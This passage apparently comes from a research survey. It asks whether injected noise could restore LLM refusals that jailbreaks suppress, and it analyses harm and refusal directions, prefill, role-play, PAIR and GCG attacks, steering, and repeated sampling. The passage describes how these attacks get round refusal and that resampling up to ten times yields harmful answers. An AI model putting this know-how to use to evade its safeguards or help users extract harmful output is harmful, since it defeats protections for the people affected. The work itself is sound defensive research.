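The persona result looks like the best case for stochastic resonance, but the harmless prompts used for comparison had no persona around them. A persona prompt may raise the harm projection by mentioning rules and forbidden behaviour, whatever the user then asks for. An experimenter has to put harmless requests in the same framing to show that recognition of the harm in the request survives.

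Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, and put both into the same role-play text. Then they compared the gap between harmful and harmless activations with and without the role-play:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

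Here $r$ is the average activation for plain harmful requests minus the average for plain harmless ones, and $\delta$ is the same difference inside the role-play. The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If $r$ were (4, 0) and $\delta$ were (3, 2), $\rho$ would be 12/16, or 0.75, so three quarters of the original gap would remain along its original direction.

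Across three model families and four role-play texts, the gap stayed strong at the tokens of the request when the jailbreak succeeded. At the markers that introduce the model's reply, it shrank and pointed in a somewhat different direction. Where the researchers could compare the two outcomes, the gap at these markers was also weaker when role-play had overturned a refusal than when the refusal had held. They call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation".

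The harm signal's survival at the request is partly guaranteed, because attention draws only on earlier text and role-play instructions that come after the request can't change the activations there. The weakening at the start of the reply is therefore more informative. Because $\rho$ compares averages over groups of requests, it doesn't measure how many individual requests kept a usable signal.

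### The evidence that harm itself fades

Other researchers have concluded that jailbreaks work by making the model represent the request as less harmful. He et al. applied probes trained on plain requests to seven kinds of jailbreak in five models. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified three of the attacks (ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception) as safe at every layer. They classified others, including PAIR, as safe in the early layers but as harmful by the last.

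But He and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations follow refusal and not harm. Two of the three types of probe also produced directions that translated into words like "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" at the other. A "safe" reading may therefore mean only that the model was about to comply. This would also explain why PAIR prompts registered as harmful on He and colleagues' probes but not along Chua and colleagues' harmfulness direction. Both results are consistent with PAIR lowering the harm signal while the refusal signal stays active.

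He and colleagues' analysis of attention heads suggests why a model may answer even when its refusal signal is active. In Llama 2 7B, they identified the head that contributes most to words of refusal and another that contributes most to words of agreement. Under PAIR and under GCG suffixes, the refusal head stayed at 0.9997 of its level on plain harmful requests. But the agreement head, which is almost inactive on plain harmful requests, rose to 0.98 of its level on harmless ones. Something seems to have outweighed a strong refusal signal in these two cases. DeepInception had the more expected effect, cutting the refusal head to 0.10 and raising the agreement head to 1.00. He and colleagues say that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components, but their own measurements for PAIR and GCG show no meaningful suppression in this model.

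*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the harm signal itself can fall, because it measures the signal at the end of the instruction. Ball and colleagues tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts and computed the cosine similarity between the model's activations and a harmfulness direction. In most models, the effective jailbreaks noticeably lowered this similarity.

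The size of the drop in the harm signal did not reliably predict whether an attack worked. The two attacks that lowered the signal most did not have the highest success rates, and one persona attack succeeded about 96% of the time in Qwen 1.5 14B with a comparatively small drop. Ball and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may register the harm without triggering a refusal, or its tendency to follow instructions may prevail. A harm signal would remain in either case.

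They also tested how much of a jailbreak's effect depends on changing the model's representation of harm. For each type of jailbreak, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between activations with and without the jailbreak, and subtracted it while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to an average of 2%. When they first removed the harmfulness direction from the vector, the rate fell only to 48%. The corresponding figures were 0% and 58% in Llama 2 13B, but 5% and 7% in MPT 7B, so the harmfulness direction played almost no part there. Lowering the harm signal is evidently a major way jailbreaks succeed in most of these models, but not the only way.

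Yeo and colleagues found a similar difference between models. They took prompts that disguise a harmful request in innocent-looking language and had GPT-4o restate each request openly. They kept the cases in which the model being tested answered the disguised version but refused the open one. The table shows how much lower feature activity was for the disguised version than for the open one, with failed jailbreaks for comparison.

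| Model | Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | Refusal features, jailbreak failed | Harm features, jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 49% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 10% | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks barely changed the harm features and mainly affected refusal. In Gemma, they halved the harm features, but much of that drop occurred at the final chat markers, where harm and refusal are harder to separate.

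A weaker harm signal counts against stochastic resonance only if it falls to the level of harmless requests in the same framing. Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain harmful ones, which shows how much signal was lost but not whether any remains above the harmless level. Chua and colleagues found that code obfuscation lowered Llama's projection onto the harmfulness direction to about the level of ordinary harmless requests, and PAIR lowered it further. But that direction was derived from plain requests, and the model might represent harm in disguised ones along another direction.

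### Would a stronger signal restore refusal?

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to reverse the effect of role-play by adding back the difference between the plain gap and the role-play gap at the markers before the reply, and refusals returned. They first tested this change on the same requests they had used to compute it. In later experiments on individual parts of the role-play text, they chose the settings on one set of requests and tested them on another, and reversing selected changes again restored refusal. Their results support the idea that a weakened signal near the start of the reply lets the model answer. But the signal at that position probably tracks refusal more closely than harm, so the experiment doesn't establish that strengthening the harm signal earlier in the model's processing would also restore refusal.

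*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides a sharper test, using an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. The attack leaves the prompt unchanged, so it cannot affect the harm signal at the end of the prompt. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe still gave the harmful requests that the model answered an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests, so a strong harm signal is not enough to make the model refuse.

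The strength of the harm signal did matter when the attack was less powerful. Kwon weakened the attack until the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63 to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Prompt length and the number of alarming words barely predicted which requests the model refused. These results would be expected if the harm signal counteracts the attack and sometimes falls just short. However, the sample was small, and the requests also varied in topic and severity.

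Kwon then strengthened the signal by adding the harm direction to the activations of the reply while the full attack was in place. Refusals of harmful requests rose from at most 7% to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size, perpendicular to the harm direction. Refusals of harmless requests rose to 12% with the harm direction and 3% with the random ones. When Kwon computed the harm direction from separate prompts, the model refused 42% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for random directions. So the model does respond to a stronger harm signal at least some of the time, and not just to any disturbance.

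The controls also show that the effects of disturbing a model's activations can easily be mistaken for recognition of harm. The effect of a random direction ranged from 0 to 60% across 24 draws, so an unlucky choice of control could have matched the effect of the harm direction. When Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with an average harmful one, refusals returned in 100% of cases, but an average harmless activation did the same, because the replacement itself stopped the attack from controlling the reply. Ball and colleagues saw a weaker effect when they steered with a random vector as a control, which lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 57% and 85%, depending on the model. Some of the resulting answers no longer addressed the question.

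Adding the harm direction to the first half of the reply worked about as well as adding it throughout. Adding it to the second half had little effect, and adding it to the prompt had none. This limits what noise in the prompt could achieve against such an attack.

Yeo and colleagues appended adversarial suffixes to harmful instructions and tracked the refusal features token by token. In an example from Gemma, a word that framed the request as fiction caused a large drop in these features. Suppressing the harm features would have lowered refusal considerably before that word, but much less after it. The word may have disconnected harm from refusal, or so little refusal may have remained that little was left to suppress. If the connection was lost, amplifying the harm signal would do little to restore refusal, even if a probe could read the signal clearly.

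### When the signal arrives late

A harm signal can also reappear after the model has begun to answer. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. They measured the replies to each type of jailbreak along these directions, at the token where the signal peaked for that type. Under persona framing and PAIR, both signals were as strong as in other harmful replies. Under code obfuscation, they were moderate but still distinct from those in harmless replies. The model still kept answering. Because these directions come from replies, the signals may reflect the harmful text the model has just produced rather than late recognition that the request is harmful.

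He et al. observed the opposite order in some jailbreaks, where the model apologized first and then answered anyway. In one case, the refusal head was active for the first few tokens, and then its activity subsided. Restoring the opening words of a refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will withhold the answer.

As a remedy, Chua and colleagues retrained the model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions become active together on harmful requests, both in the prompt and during the reply. This reduced the average attack success rate across four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The success rate of code obfuscation fell less, from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen.

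Chua and colleagues attribute the training's weak result on code obfuscation to the lack of a signal to amplify. If they are right, added noise would have no signal to amplify either.

### What stochastic resonance predicts in each case

Yeo and colleagues' figures for refusal features give a rough idea of how much noise could help. In the worked example, a plain harmful request had a signal of 1.4 and the threshold was 1. A 40% reduction, as in Llama, would leave a signal of 0.84, and at the best noise level the hit rate would exceed the false-alarm rate by about 0.35. A 73% reduction, as in Gemma, would leave a signal of 0.38, and the largest difference would be about 0.11. The threshold is invented, and the calculation assumes that harmless requests produce no signal, so only the contrast between the two models is meaningful.

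The predictions in the table below are inferred from the theory. No experiment in this section raised the noise level in steps and measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests written in the same framing.

| State of the harm signal | Where it seems to occur | What stochastic resonance predicts (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, but refusal suppressed | Persona framing and role-play; disguised requests in Llama 3.1 8B | Moderate noise helps if a weak remnant still reaches the refusal stage, and should work best near the start of the reply. If the connection is gone, noise at any level is useless. |
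| Weakened | Many effective jailbreaks in Vicuna and Qwen 1.5; disguised requests in Gemma 2 2B | Refusals of harmful requests rise faster than refusals of harmless ones, up to a peak. The less signal survives, the smaller the benefit. |
| Absent | Possibly code obfuscation, and PAIR in Llama 3.1 8B | Noise affects harmful and harmless requests alike. If it restores refusal selectively, it must be doing so by some other mechanism, such as damaging the disguise. |
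| Late | Persona framing and PAIR, once the reply is under way | Noise in the prompt can't amplify a signal that doesn't exist yet. Noise during the reply might trigger a refusal part-way through, after some harmful text has already appeared. |

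## Is refusal a threshold?

When a harm signal survives a jailbreak, noise can help it trigger refusal only if the model's readout acts much like a fixed threshold. Whether it does depends on how the chance of refusal changes as the signal grows.

With a hard threshold, the model always refuses above a certain signal and never below it. With a steep smooth curve, the chance of refusal climbs from near zero to near one over a narrow range. A shallower curve leaves a wide band in which the model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers the same prompt. One formula covers all three:

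$$P(\text{refuse}) = Q\!\left(\frac{1-s}{w}\right)$$

$s$ is the harm signal, 1 is the threshold from the earlier worked example, and $w$ is the width of the curve. The smooth curve again acts as a hard threshold with built-in noise, here of standard deviation $w$. The table applies the curve to the jailbroken request, with a signal of 0.6, and the harmless one, with a signal of 0. "Difference" is again the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

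| Width $w$ | Hit rate, no added noise | Difference, no added noise | Best noise to add | Difference at best noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard threshold) | 0% | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 (steep curve) | 2% | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 (wide band) | 21% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 1 (very wide band) | 34% | 0.19 | none | 0.19 |

Adding noise can help a lot if refusal has a hard threshold or a steep curve, but it helps hardly at all when the request lies well inside the band. The model already refuses some attempts there, so a defender could run the prompt several times and count the refusals without adding noise.

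### How scores become a refusal

The layers of a language model compute smoothly varying numbers, and the abrupt step comes at the end, when software picks a token. Suppose that only two openings are possible, one that refuses and one that complies, and that the refusing one leads by $d$ logits. At temperature $T$, the chance of the refusing opening is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

At temperature zero the higher score always wins, so the model's smooth computation ends in a hard threshold at $d = 0$. If the refusing opening trails by 2 logits, the sampler still picks it 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 27% of the time at temperature 2. If it trails by 6, those rates fall to 0.2% and 5%. Sampling at temperature $T$ is equivalent to adding noise to $d$ with a standard deviation of about $1.8T$, and any noise that a defender injects adds to this.

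The opening of a reply matters because later tokens depend on it. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen 2.5 7B gave to a set of harmful requests began with the same few words of apology. They also trained a linear classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began. Given one prompt that the model would refuse at temperature zero and one that it would not, the classifier scored the first higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models they tested. A single weighted sum of the activation's values therefore predicts refusal almost perfectly, as it would if refusal were a threshold on one number. But this sum predicts the coming refusal, and the harm signal at earlier tokens may contribute to it only weakly.

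The first token doesn't fully determine the response either, because each later token is also sampled and gives noise another chance to change it. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen's samples for prompts it would normally refuse departed from the usual refusal opening within four tokens. About half of these no longer matched any known refusal. The others refused in different words, and a late-layer feature associated with refusal was active about half as often.

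Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, often decide whether to refuse before the reply begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) measured how much the harmfulness of answers to the same prompt varied between samples. Holding the reasoning fixed reduced this variation in all four models and roughly halved it in two. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering affected refusal less when the reasoning was fixed than when the model could rewrite it while being steered. Noise added only at the start of the reply may therefore come too late, because the reasoning has already influenced the decision.

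### Asking the same thing again

Repeated sampling gives some idea of how wide the band is. Howard and colleagues gave their seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for refusal. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature zero, they sampled ten replies from that model at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of these replies were still coherent refusals. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model and prompt set, received at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

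Temperature 2 is far above normal settings. Larsen's tests on plain harmful requests used temperatures no higher than 1, with five random seeds at each. The verdict changed between seeds for 5 to 12% of requests at temperature zero, depending on the model, and for 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Most requests were far from the band. For Llama 3.1 8B, 68% received the same verdict in all 20 runs, and only 14% fell below 80% agreement. These unstable requests were concentrated in certain subjects. Agreement fell below 80% for 89% of requests for copyrighted text but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. This instability may reflect unclear training about what counts as harmful more than a weak harm signal.

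A model that reliably refuses a request can still occasionally answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put each of 313 plain harmful requests to five models 10,000 times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests at temperature zero, but over the 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

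The two-opening formula suggests why such rare failures occur. When one opening is far behind, its chance falls tenfold for every further $2.3T$ logits, but it never reaches zero. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, which would take a shift of only a few logits. (A harmful answer depends on many tokens, so this is a rough account.)

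For stochastic resonance, the most important number is how often a model refuses a jailbroken prompt that it usually answers. Neither Larsen nor Angell and colleagues used jailbreaks, and Howard and colleagues' main measures count refusals lost through sampling. None of these results shows whether successful jailbreaks typically leave a prompt just short of refusal or far from it.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) argues that refusal has sharp transitions. Gondil put 300 requests to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found almost none with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. However, the rates came from about three phrasings of each request. With three trials, the only possible rates are 0, 33, 67 and 100%, so the gap in the middle was nearly guaranteed. Gondil's other evidence is the jump in refusal rate from 0.3% for requests labelled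 "borderline" to 57% for those labelled "likely harmful". But the average would be 57% whether models always refused some of the requests and never refused the rest, or refused each one about 57% of the time.

*Can Typos Cause Harm?* (Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on harmful requests altered with typos, paraphrases and other edits that preserve meaning. The edits flipped answers in both directions, including from unsafe answers to refusals. Small random changes would have this effect on prompts near a refusal threshold. An experimenter who edits a jailbreak and sees a refusal return therefore also has to count the refusals that similar edits remove. *Furina*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, likewise describes an unstable region around refusal rather than a near-binary threshold, with small perturbations making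 the outcome random in that region.

### Turning up the push towards refusal

Steering shows the curve more directly because the researcher sets the steering strength. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B at four strengths along each of their 11 refusal directions. With a direction computed from general safety refusals, the model refused 95% of harmful prompts at strength 10 and 100% at strength 60. It also refused 25% of harmless prompts at strength 10, 59% at strength 30 and 99% at strength 60.

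The gradual rise for harmless prompts could come from each prompt having a gradual curve, or from each having a hard threshold at a different strength, because the average would rise smoothly either way. To tell which, an experimenter would have to run each prompt many times at each strength.

The low end of Joad and colleagues' curve is also hard to interpret. They built the test set so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. A weak push towards refusal seems to have cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to 25%, which is odd. The way the prompts were selected may explain much of this drop. Half were included because the model had handled them wrongly, and if many of those were close calls, almost any change to the model would correct some of them.

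The steering strength needed to produce a refusal also varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering increased refusals of otherwise accepted prompts greatly in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and only slightly in Gemma models. Either these models start at different distances from refusal, or they respond differently to steering of the same strength.

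Any disturbance that favours refusal when weak and breaks the model when strong can make refusals rise and then fall, which is also the pattern expected from stochastic resonance. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plots refusals of unsafe requests against steering strength for two small Qwen3 models. Refusals rose to a peak at a strength of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell almost to zero, probably because the steering had become strong enough to disrupt the model's other processing. The steering vector was fixed, so this rise and fall involved no noise.

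### Plateaus that absorb weak noise

Noise added inside the model may not reach the point of decision, because trained models appear to correct small disturbances along the way. The argument so far depends on the noise reaching that point.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". They recorded each prompt's activation at the last token after the first layer, then moved from one activation to the other in small steps, running the rest of the model at each step. The output barely changed at first, switched abruptly part-way, and then barely changed again. These flat stretches are called activation plateaus. They were absent in untrained models, and the switch became sharper with more training and in larger models,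 up to the 7 billion parameters tested. Pairs with nearly the same meaning showed no such jump, and the researchers mention Gemma as an exception to the general pattern.

None of this work concerned refusal. If its findings carry over, a plateau where the model refuses and a plateau where it answers would meet at a sharp edge, which would support the threshold picture. But weak noise would have no effect on a jailbroken prompt some distance inside the answering plateau.

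The kind of disturbance matters too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early-layer activations towards various directions, keeping their length constant, and measured the effect near the end of the network. In six models, small rotations had little effect. Directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, left the plateau sooner than mixtures of two such directions. The researchers describe the response to a disturbance $v$ as depending on

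$$\sum_i w_i\,\lvert \hat f_i^{\top} v\rvert^{p}$$

where the $\hat f_i$ are concept directions of length one and the $w_i$ are their sensitivities. If $p$ is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the overall size of the disturbance matters. A larger $p$ favours disturbances concentrated on one concept. In Gemma 2 9B, the average was about 2.4 for concept directions and 2.0 for random ones. At 2.4, a push split evenly between two equally sensitive directions counts for $2\times(1/\sqrt{2})^{2.4}\approx 0.87$ of an equally long push along one of them.

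Gaussian noise mixes a very large number of directions. If the rule held for 4,096 perpendicular directions of equal sensitivity, as it did for the pairs that the researchers tested, a disturbance spread evenly over all of them would have to be $4096^{1/2-1/2.4}=2$ times as long as a push along a single direction to leave the plateau.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret these plateaus as error correction, because a model that packs more concepts into its activations than there are dimensions has to clean up the interference between them. They acknowledge that the plateaus might instead reflect a learned robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones. All three would absorb weak noise, so a graph of refusals against noise level would start flat, and an experiment that tried only low levels would find no effect. Error correction might also remove a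 faint harm signal along with the interference, since both are small, but no experiment here tests this.

### Displaced sideways

The most serious challenge to the threshold picture is that a jailbroken prompt may not be below the threshold. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected activations from Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama, for 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and about 4,000 jailbreaks of seven kinds. In two-dimensional maps of the activations at the last token, the harmful prompts formed a cluster. Most of the jailbreaks lay outside it, and many were also away from the harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the activations being inside a closed boundary, and that the model is less sensitive to harm outside it.

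They supported this with two measurements. First, they drew a ball around the harmful activations in each layer, just large enough to hold 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations fell inside. Second, they shifted the activations of plain harmful requests by a distance $r$ in a random direction. The model refused over 99% with no shift, and refusals declined as $r$ grew, most sharply between 10 and 20 in the first layer. Reducing refusals took larger shifts in deeper layers.

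If they are right, the consequences for noise are severe. Below a flat threshold, half of all random draws move a prompt towards refusal. Outside a closed region in 4,096 dimensions, practically none do. Take a ball of radius 10 and a jailbroken prompt at distance 12 from its centre, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry. The noise has a length of about $0.1\times 64 = 6.4$ and is almost perpendicular to the line back to the centre, so the new distance is

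$$\sqrt{12^2+6.4^2}\approx 13.6$$

on nearly every draw. The prompt ends up further out, and more noise takes it further still. Noise could then restore refusal only if later layers cleaned most of it away, or if the boundary were closed in just a few dimensions.

The evidence for a closed boundary has weaknesses, however. Groups that overlap in a two-dimensional map can be perfectly separable in 4,096 dimensions. Howard and colleagues' classifier illustrates this for refusal in other models. The random shifts may also have damaged the model generally instead of carrying requests over a boundary. Gao and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase, so a garbled reply counted as a successful attack. In one example, the model refused a request after a shift of 5, answered after 30, refused again after 80, and at 100 began to write a slide presentation on the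 subject. A single closed boundary would not produce that sequence. The detailed analysis also covers only Vicuna 7B, which had little safety training of its own.

Their defence tests whether moving activations into the ball causes refusal. It deterministically pulls extreme entries of an activation towards the average and leaves typical ones almost unchanged. Afterwards, all of the jailbreak activations lay inside the ball. On 50 harmful requests, Vicuna's refusals rose from 4% to 100% under GCG suffixes and from 30% to 76% under PAIR. But under AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak text, they rose only from 6% to 44%. More than half of the AutoDAN prompts still worked from inside the supposedly safe region, so position relative to the ball can't fully determine whether the model refuses.

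Steering results are also hard to reconcile with a purely geometric account. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals reliably, and that several different directions work about equally well. (For refusals in more general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough.) The two findings are compatible if a strong push along one direction can produce a refusal even from a position far to one side. Random noise provides very little of that push because almost all of the noise lies along other directions.

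## How much noise is needed, and what it does to ordinary refusals

The third condition for stochastic resonance is that noise must improve results at some level before higher levels make them worse. In the worked threshold example, refusal started at a signal of 1. A plain harmful request had a signal of 1.4, a jailbroken one 0.6 and a harmless one 0, and the best noise level was about 0.68. That figure covers only noise along the harm signal. Noise in a real model's activations also spreads over thousands of other directions, and it affects requests that the model was already refusing.

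### The length of a useful push

If a defender adds independent Gaussian noise to all 4,096 entries of an activation, a typical push of 0.68 along the harm signal requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.68 in every entry. The whole noise vector is then about 43 units long, 64 times the length of the push. Harmful and harmless requests are 1.4 units apart in the example, so the noise moves the activation about 31 times that distance.

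Whether a model can tolerate this much noise depends on how long its activations are in the same units. Two invented examples illustrate this. If the gap between harmful and harmless requests were a tenth of an activation's length, the activation would be 14 units long and the noise three times as long. If the gap were a fiftieth, the activation would be 70 units long and the noise about 60% as long. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the activations of Llama 3 8B at up to 12% of their standard deviation. At 12%, the model's average accuracy on general tests had already fallen from 68% to 52%.

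A defender who knows the refusal direction can avoid the waste by adding a random multiple of that direction alone. The typical push is still 0.68, but the added vector is 0.68 units long instead of 43. Noise spread over five perpendicular directions, the most in any refusal cone described earlier, would be only about 1.5 units long. But half of the random draws push away from refusal, so a constant push toward refusal would work better.

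A steering vector's direction matters a great deal for refusal, even when the vector wasn't chosen to affect it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested steering vectors for various behaviours in six models, using simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, and the change correlated with the vector's overlap with the refusal direction. The vectors were fixed, unlike noise, but the results suggest that a random draw along the refusal direction could also raise or lower the attack success rate.

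### Between the noise and the decision

The estimate of 43 units assumes that the noise goes straight from the activation to the decision. But most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step (normalisation). A long noise vector takes up most of that length and leaves less for the harm signal.

Take the activation of 14 units with noise of 43. The two are almost perpendicular, so together they are about 46 units long, and rescaling the result to 14 multiplies everything by 0.31. The jailbroken signal shrinks from 0.6 to 0.18, the plain harmful signal from 1.4 to 0.43, and the typical random push from 0.68 to 0.21. If the threshold applies to the rescaled vector, it is still at 1, and now both requests are well below it. For a signal $s$, an activation of length $L$ and $d$ entries, the chance of refusal is

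$$P(\text{refuse}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1+d\sigma^2/L^2}-s}{\sigma}\right)$$

The table gives the results for $\sigma = 0.68$ and $d = 4096$.

| Activation length | Jailbroken requests refused | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 28% | 28% | 7% |
| 70 units (gap is a fiftieth) | 20% | 37% | 4% |
| 14 units (gap is a tenth) | 0.004% | 99.7% | 0% |

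Reducing the noise doesn't make the method work with the shorter activation. The best noise level for restoring refusals is about 0.29, where the model refuses roughly 0.01% of jailbroken requests and answers about 80% of the plain harmful ones. With normalisation, even unbiased noise therefore makes refusal less likely, because rescaling weakens the existing signal. This calculation is crude because it applies the rescaling once, just before the decision, and ignores any noise the intervening layers might remove.

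Those layers do seem to remove disturbances. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors representing concepts to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the disturbance along the added vector decayed exponentially over the following layers, and the activation drifted back towards its original direction. If random noise decays in the same way, a defender who adds it early has to add more.

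A defender could add fresh noise at every layer. If each layer passed on 80% of the noise it received and the defender then added fresh noise of $\sigma$, the total would level off at $\sigma/\sqrt{1-0.8^2}$, or about $1.7\sigma$. With no decay, it would reach $\sqrt{32}\,\sigma$, or about $5.7\sigma$, after 32 layers. The defender could therefore add less noise at each layer, but the noise in every other direction would build up at the same rate, so the total would still be 64 times the useful part. The ratio would improve only if the layers erased meaningless directions faster than the harm direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models respond somewhat more to concept directions than to mixtures, which hints at a small advantage of this kind.

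The effect also depends on whether each token gets its own noise. Suppose the model bases its decision on an equal average over 25 tokens of the request. Independent noise on each token partly cancels in the average, which reduces a push of 0.68 to 0.14. The defender would need five times as much noise on every token to restore it. Adding the same random vector to all 25 tokens avoids this cancellation, but that vector is then a steering vector in an unknown direction, and a single draw determines the outcome for the whole request.

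The effect of noise can build up during a reply, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. In Gu, Huang and colleagues' *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), random disturbances at every generated token changed the model's output probabilities more and more as the reply went on.

### Refusals gained and refusals lost

In the best case for noise, which ignores normalisation, the model at $\sigma = 0.68$ refuses 28% of the jailbroken requests but answers 28% of the plain ones, because the two kinds of request lie equally far from the threshold. Whether this makes the model safer depends on the mix of the two, shown here for 1,000 harmful requests.

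| Jailbroken share | Harmful answers without noise | Refusals gained | Refusals lost | Harmful answers with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 250 | 322 |
| 50% | 500 | 139 | 139 | 500 |
| 90% | 900 | 250 | 28 | 678 |

If most harmful requests come without a jailbreak, the noise more than triples the number of harmful answers. Testing only jailbroken prompts would not show this increase, and would instead show a 28% improvement in every row.

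More generally, let $a$ be the distance of the jailbroken request below the threshold and $c$ the distance of the plain one above it. Noise reduces the total number of harmful answers only if the jailbroken share exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{Q(c/\sigma)}{Q(a/\sigma)+Q(c/\sigma)}$$

When the distances are equal, the break-even share is one half at every noise level, so tuning the noise doesn't help. The share is lower if plain requests are well above the threshold. With a plain signal of 2 instead of 1.4, it falls to about 20% at $\sigma = 0.68$ and about 4% at $\sigma = 0.4$, where the noise restores 16% of refusals on jailbroken requests and loses only 0.6% of those on plain ones. Normalisation hurts the defender here too. For the 70-unit activation with a plain signal of 1.4, it raises the break-even share to about 65%.

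These figures also apply to a single attempt. If every attempt gets fresh noise and a plain harmful request succeeds 28% of the time, a user who sends it up to ten times has a 96% chance of getting an answer that would have required a jailbreak without the noise.

A simple way to avoid losing these refusals is to run each request without noise first. If the model refuses, the refusal stands; otherwise, the defender runs the request again with noise. This takes extra computation, but the noise can then only add refusals, not remove them. The model would still refuse 7% of harmless requests at $\sigma = 0.68$. The method also needs an automatic way to recognise refusals, and it doesn't help if the noise fails to restore them.

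### Refusals lost in experiments

Liu and colleagues measured how Llama 3 8B's refusals change as noise increases, using harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. They do not mention adding jailbreak wording to the requests. They scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier, with Llama Guard 3, and by checking for stock refusal phrases. They give the noise level as a percentage of the activations' standard deviation.

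| Noise level | Harmful (HarmBench classifier) | Unsafe (Llama Guard 3) | No refusal phrase | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 67.8% |
| 5% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% | 65.0% |
| 8% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 60.6% |
| 10% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% | 56.9% |
| 12% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% | 51.8% |

Harmful answers increased even at the lowest noise level tested, and had roughly doubled on every measure at 8% noise. No noise level appeared to make the language model refuse more often. The threshold model predicts this loss of refusals for plain requests, but the totals could hide some gains. The language model answered about a tenth of the requests without noise, and noise may have made it refuse some of those while making it answer a larger number that it had previously refused. Checking this would require counting the changes in each direction.

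When noise rose from 10% to 12% (the last row), HarmBench's classifier labeled slightly fewer answers harmful, but the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from 31.5% to 56.0%. The model was refusing much less often, and probably writing answers too poor to count as harmful. Someone who looked only at the first column might wrongly conclude that the extra noise had started to help.

Qwen2 7B is an even clearer case. When Liu and colleagues rounded its weights and activations to four bits each, a deterministic disturbance rather than random noise, the model stopped producing sensible text and its perplexity rose from 8 to over 3,000. HarmBench's classifier then rated 0% of its replies harmful, even though none of them contained a refusal phrase and Llama Guard rated 72% unsafe.

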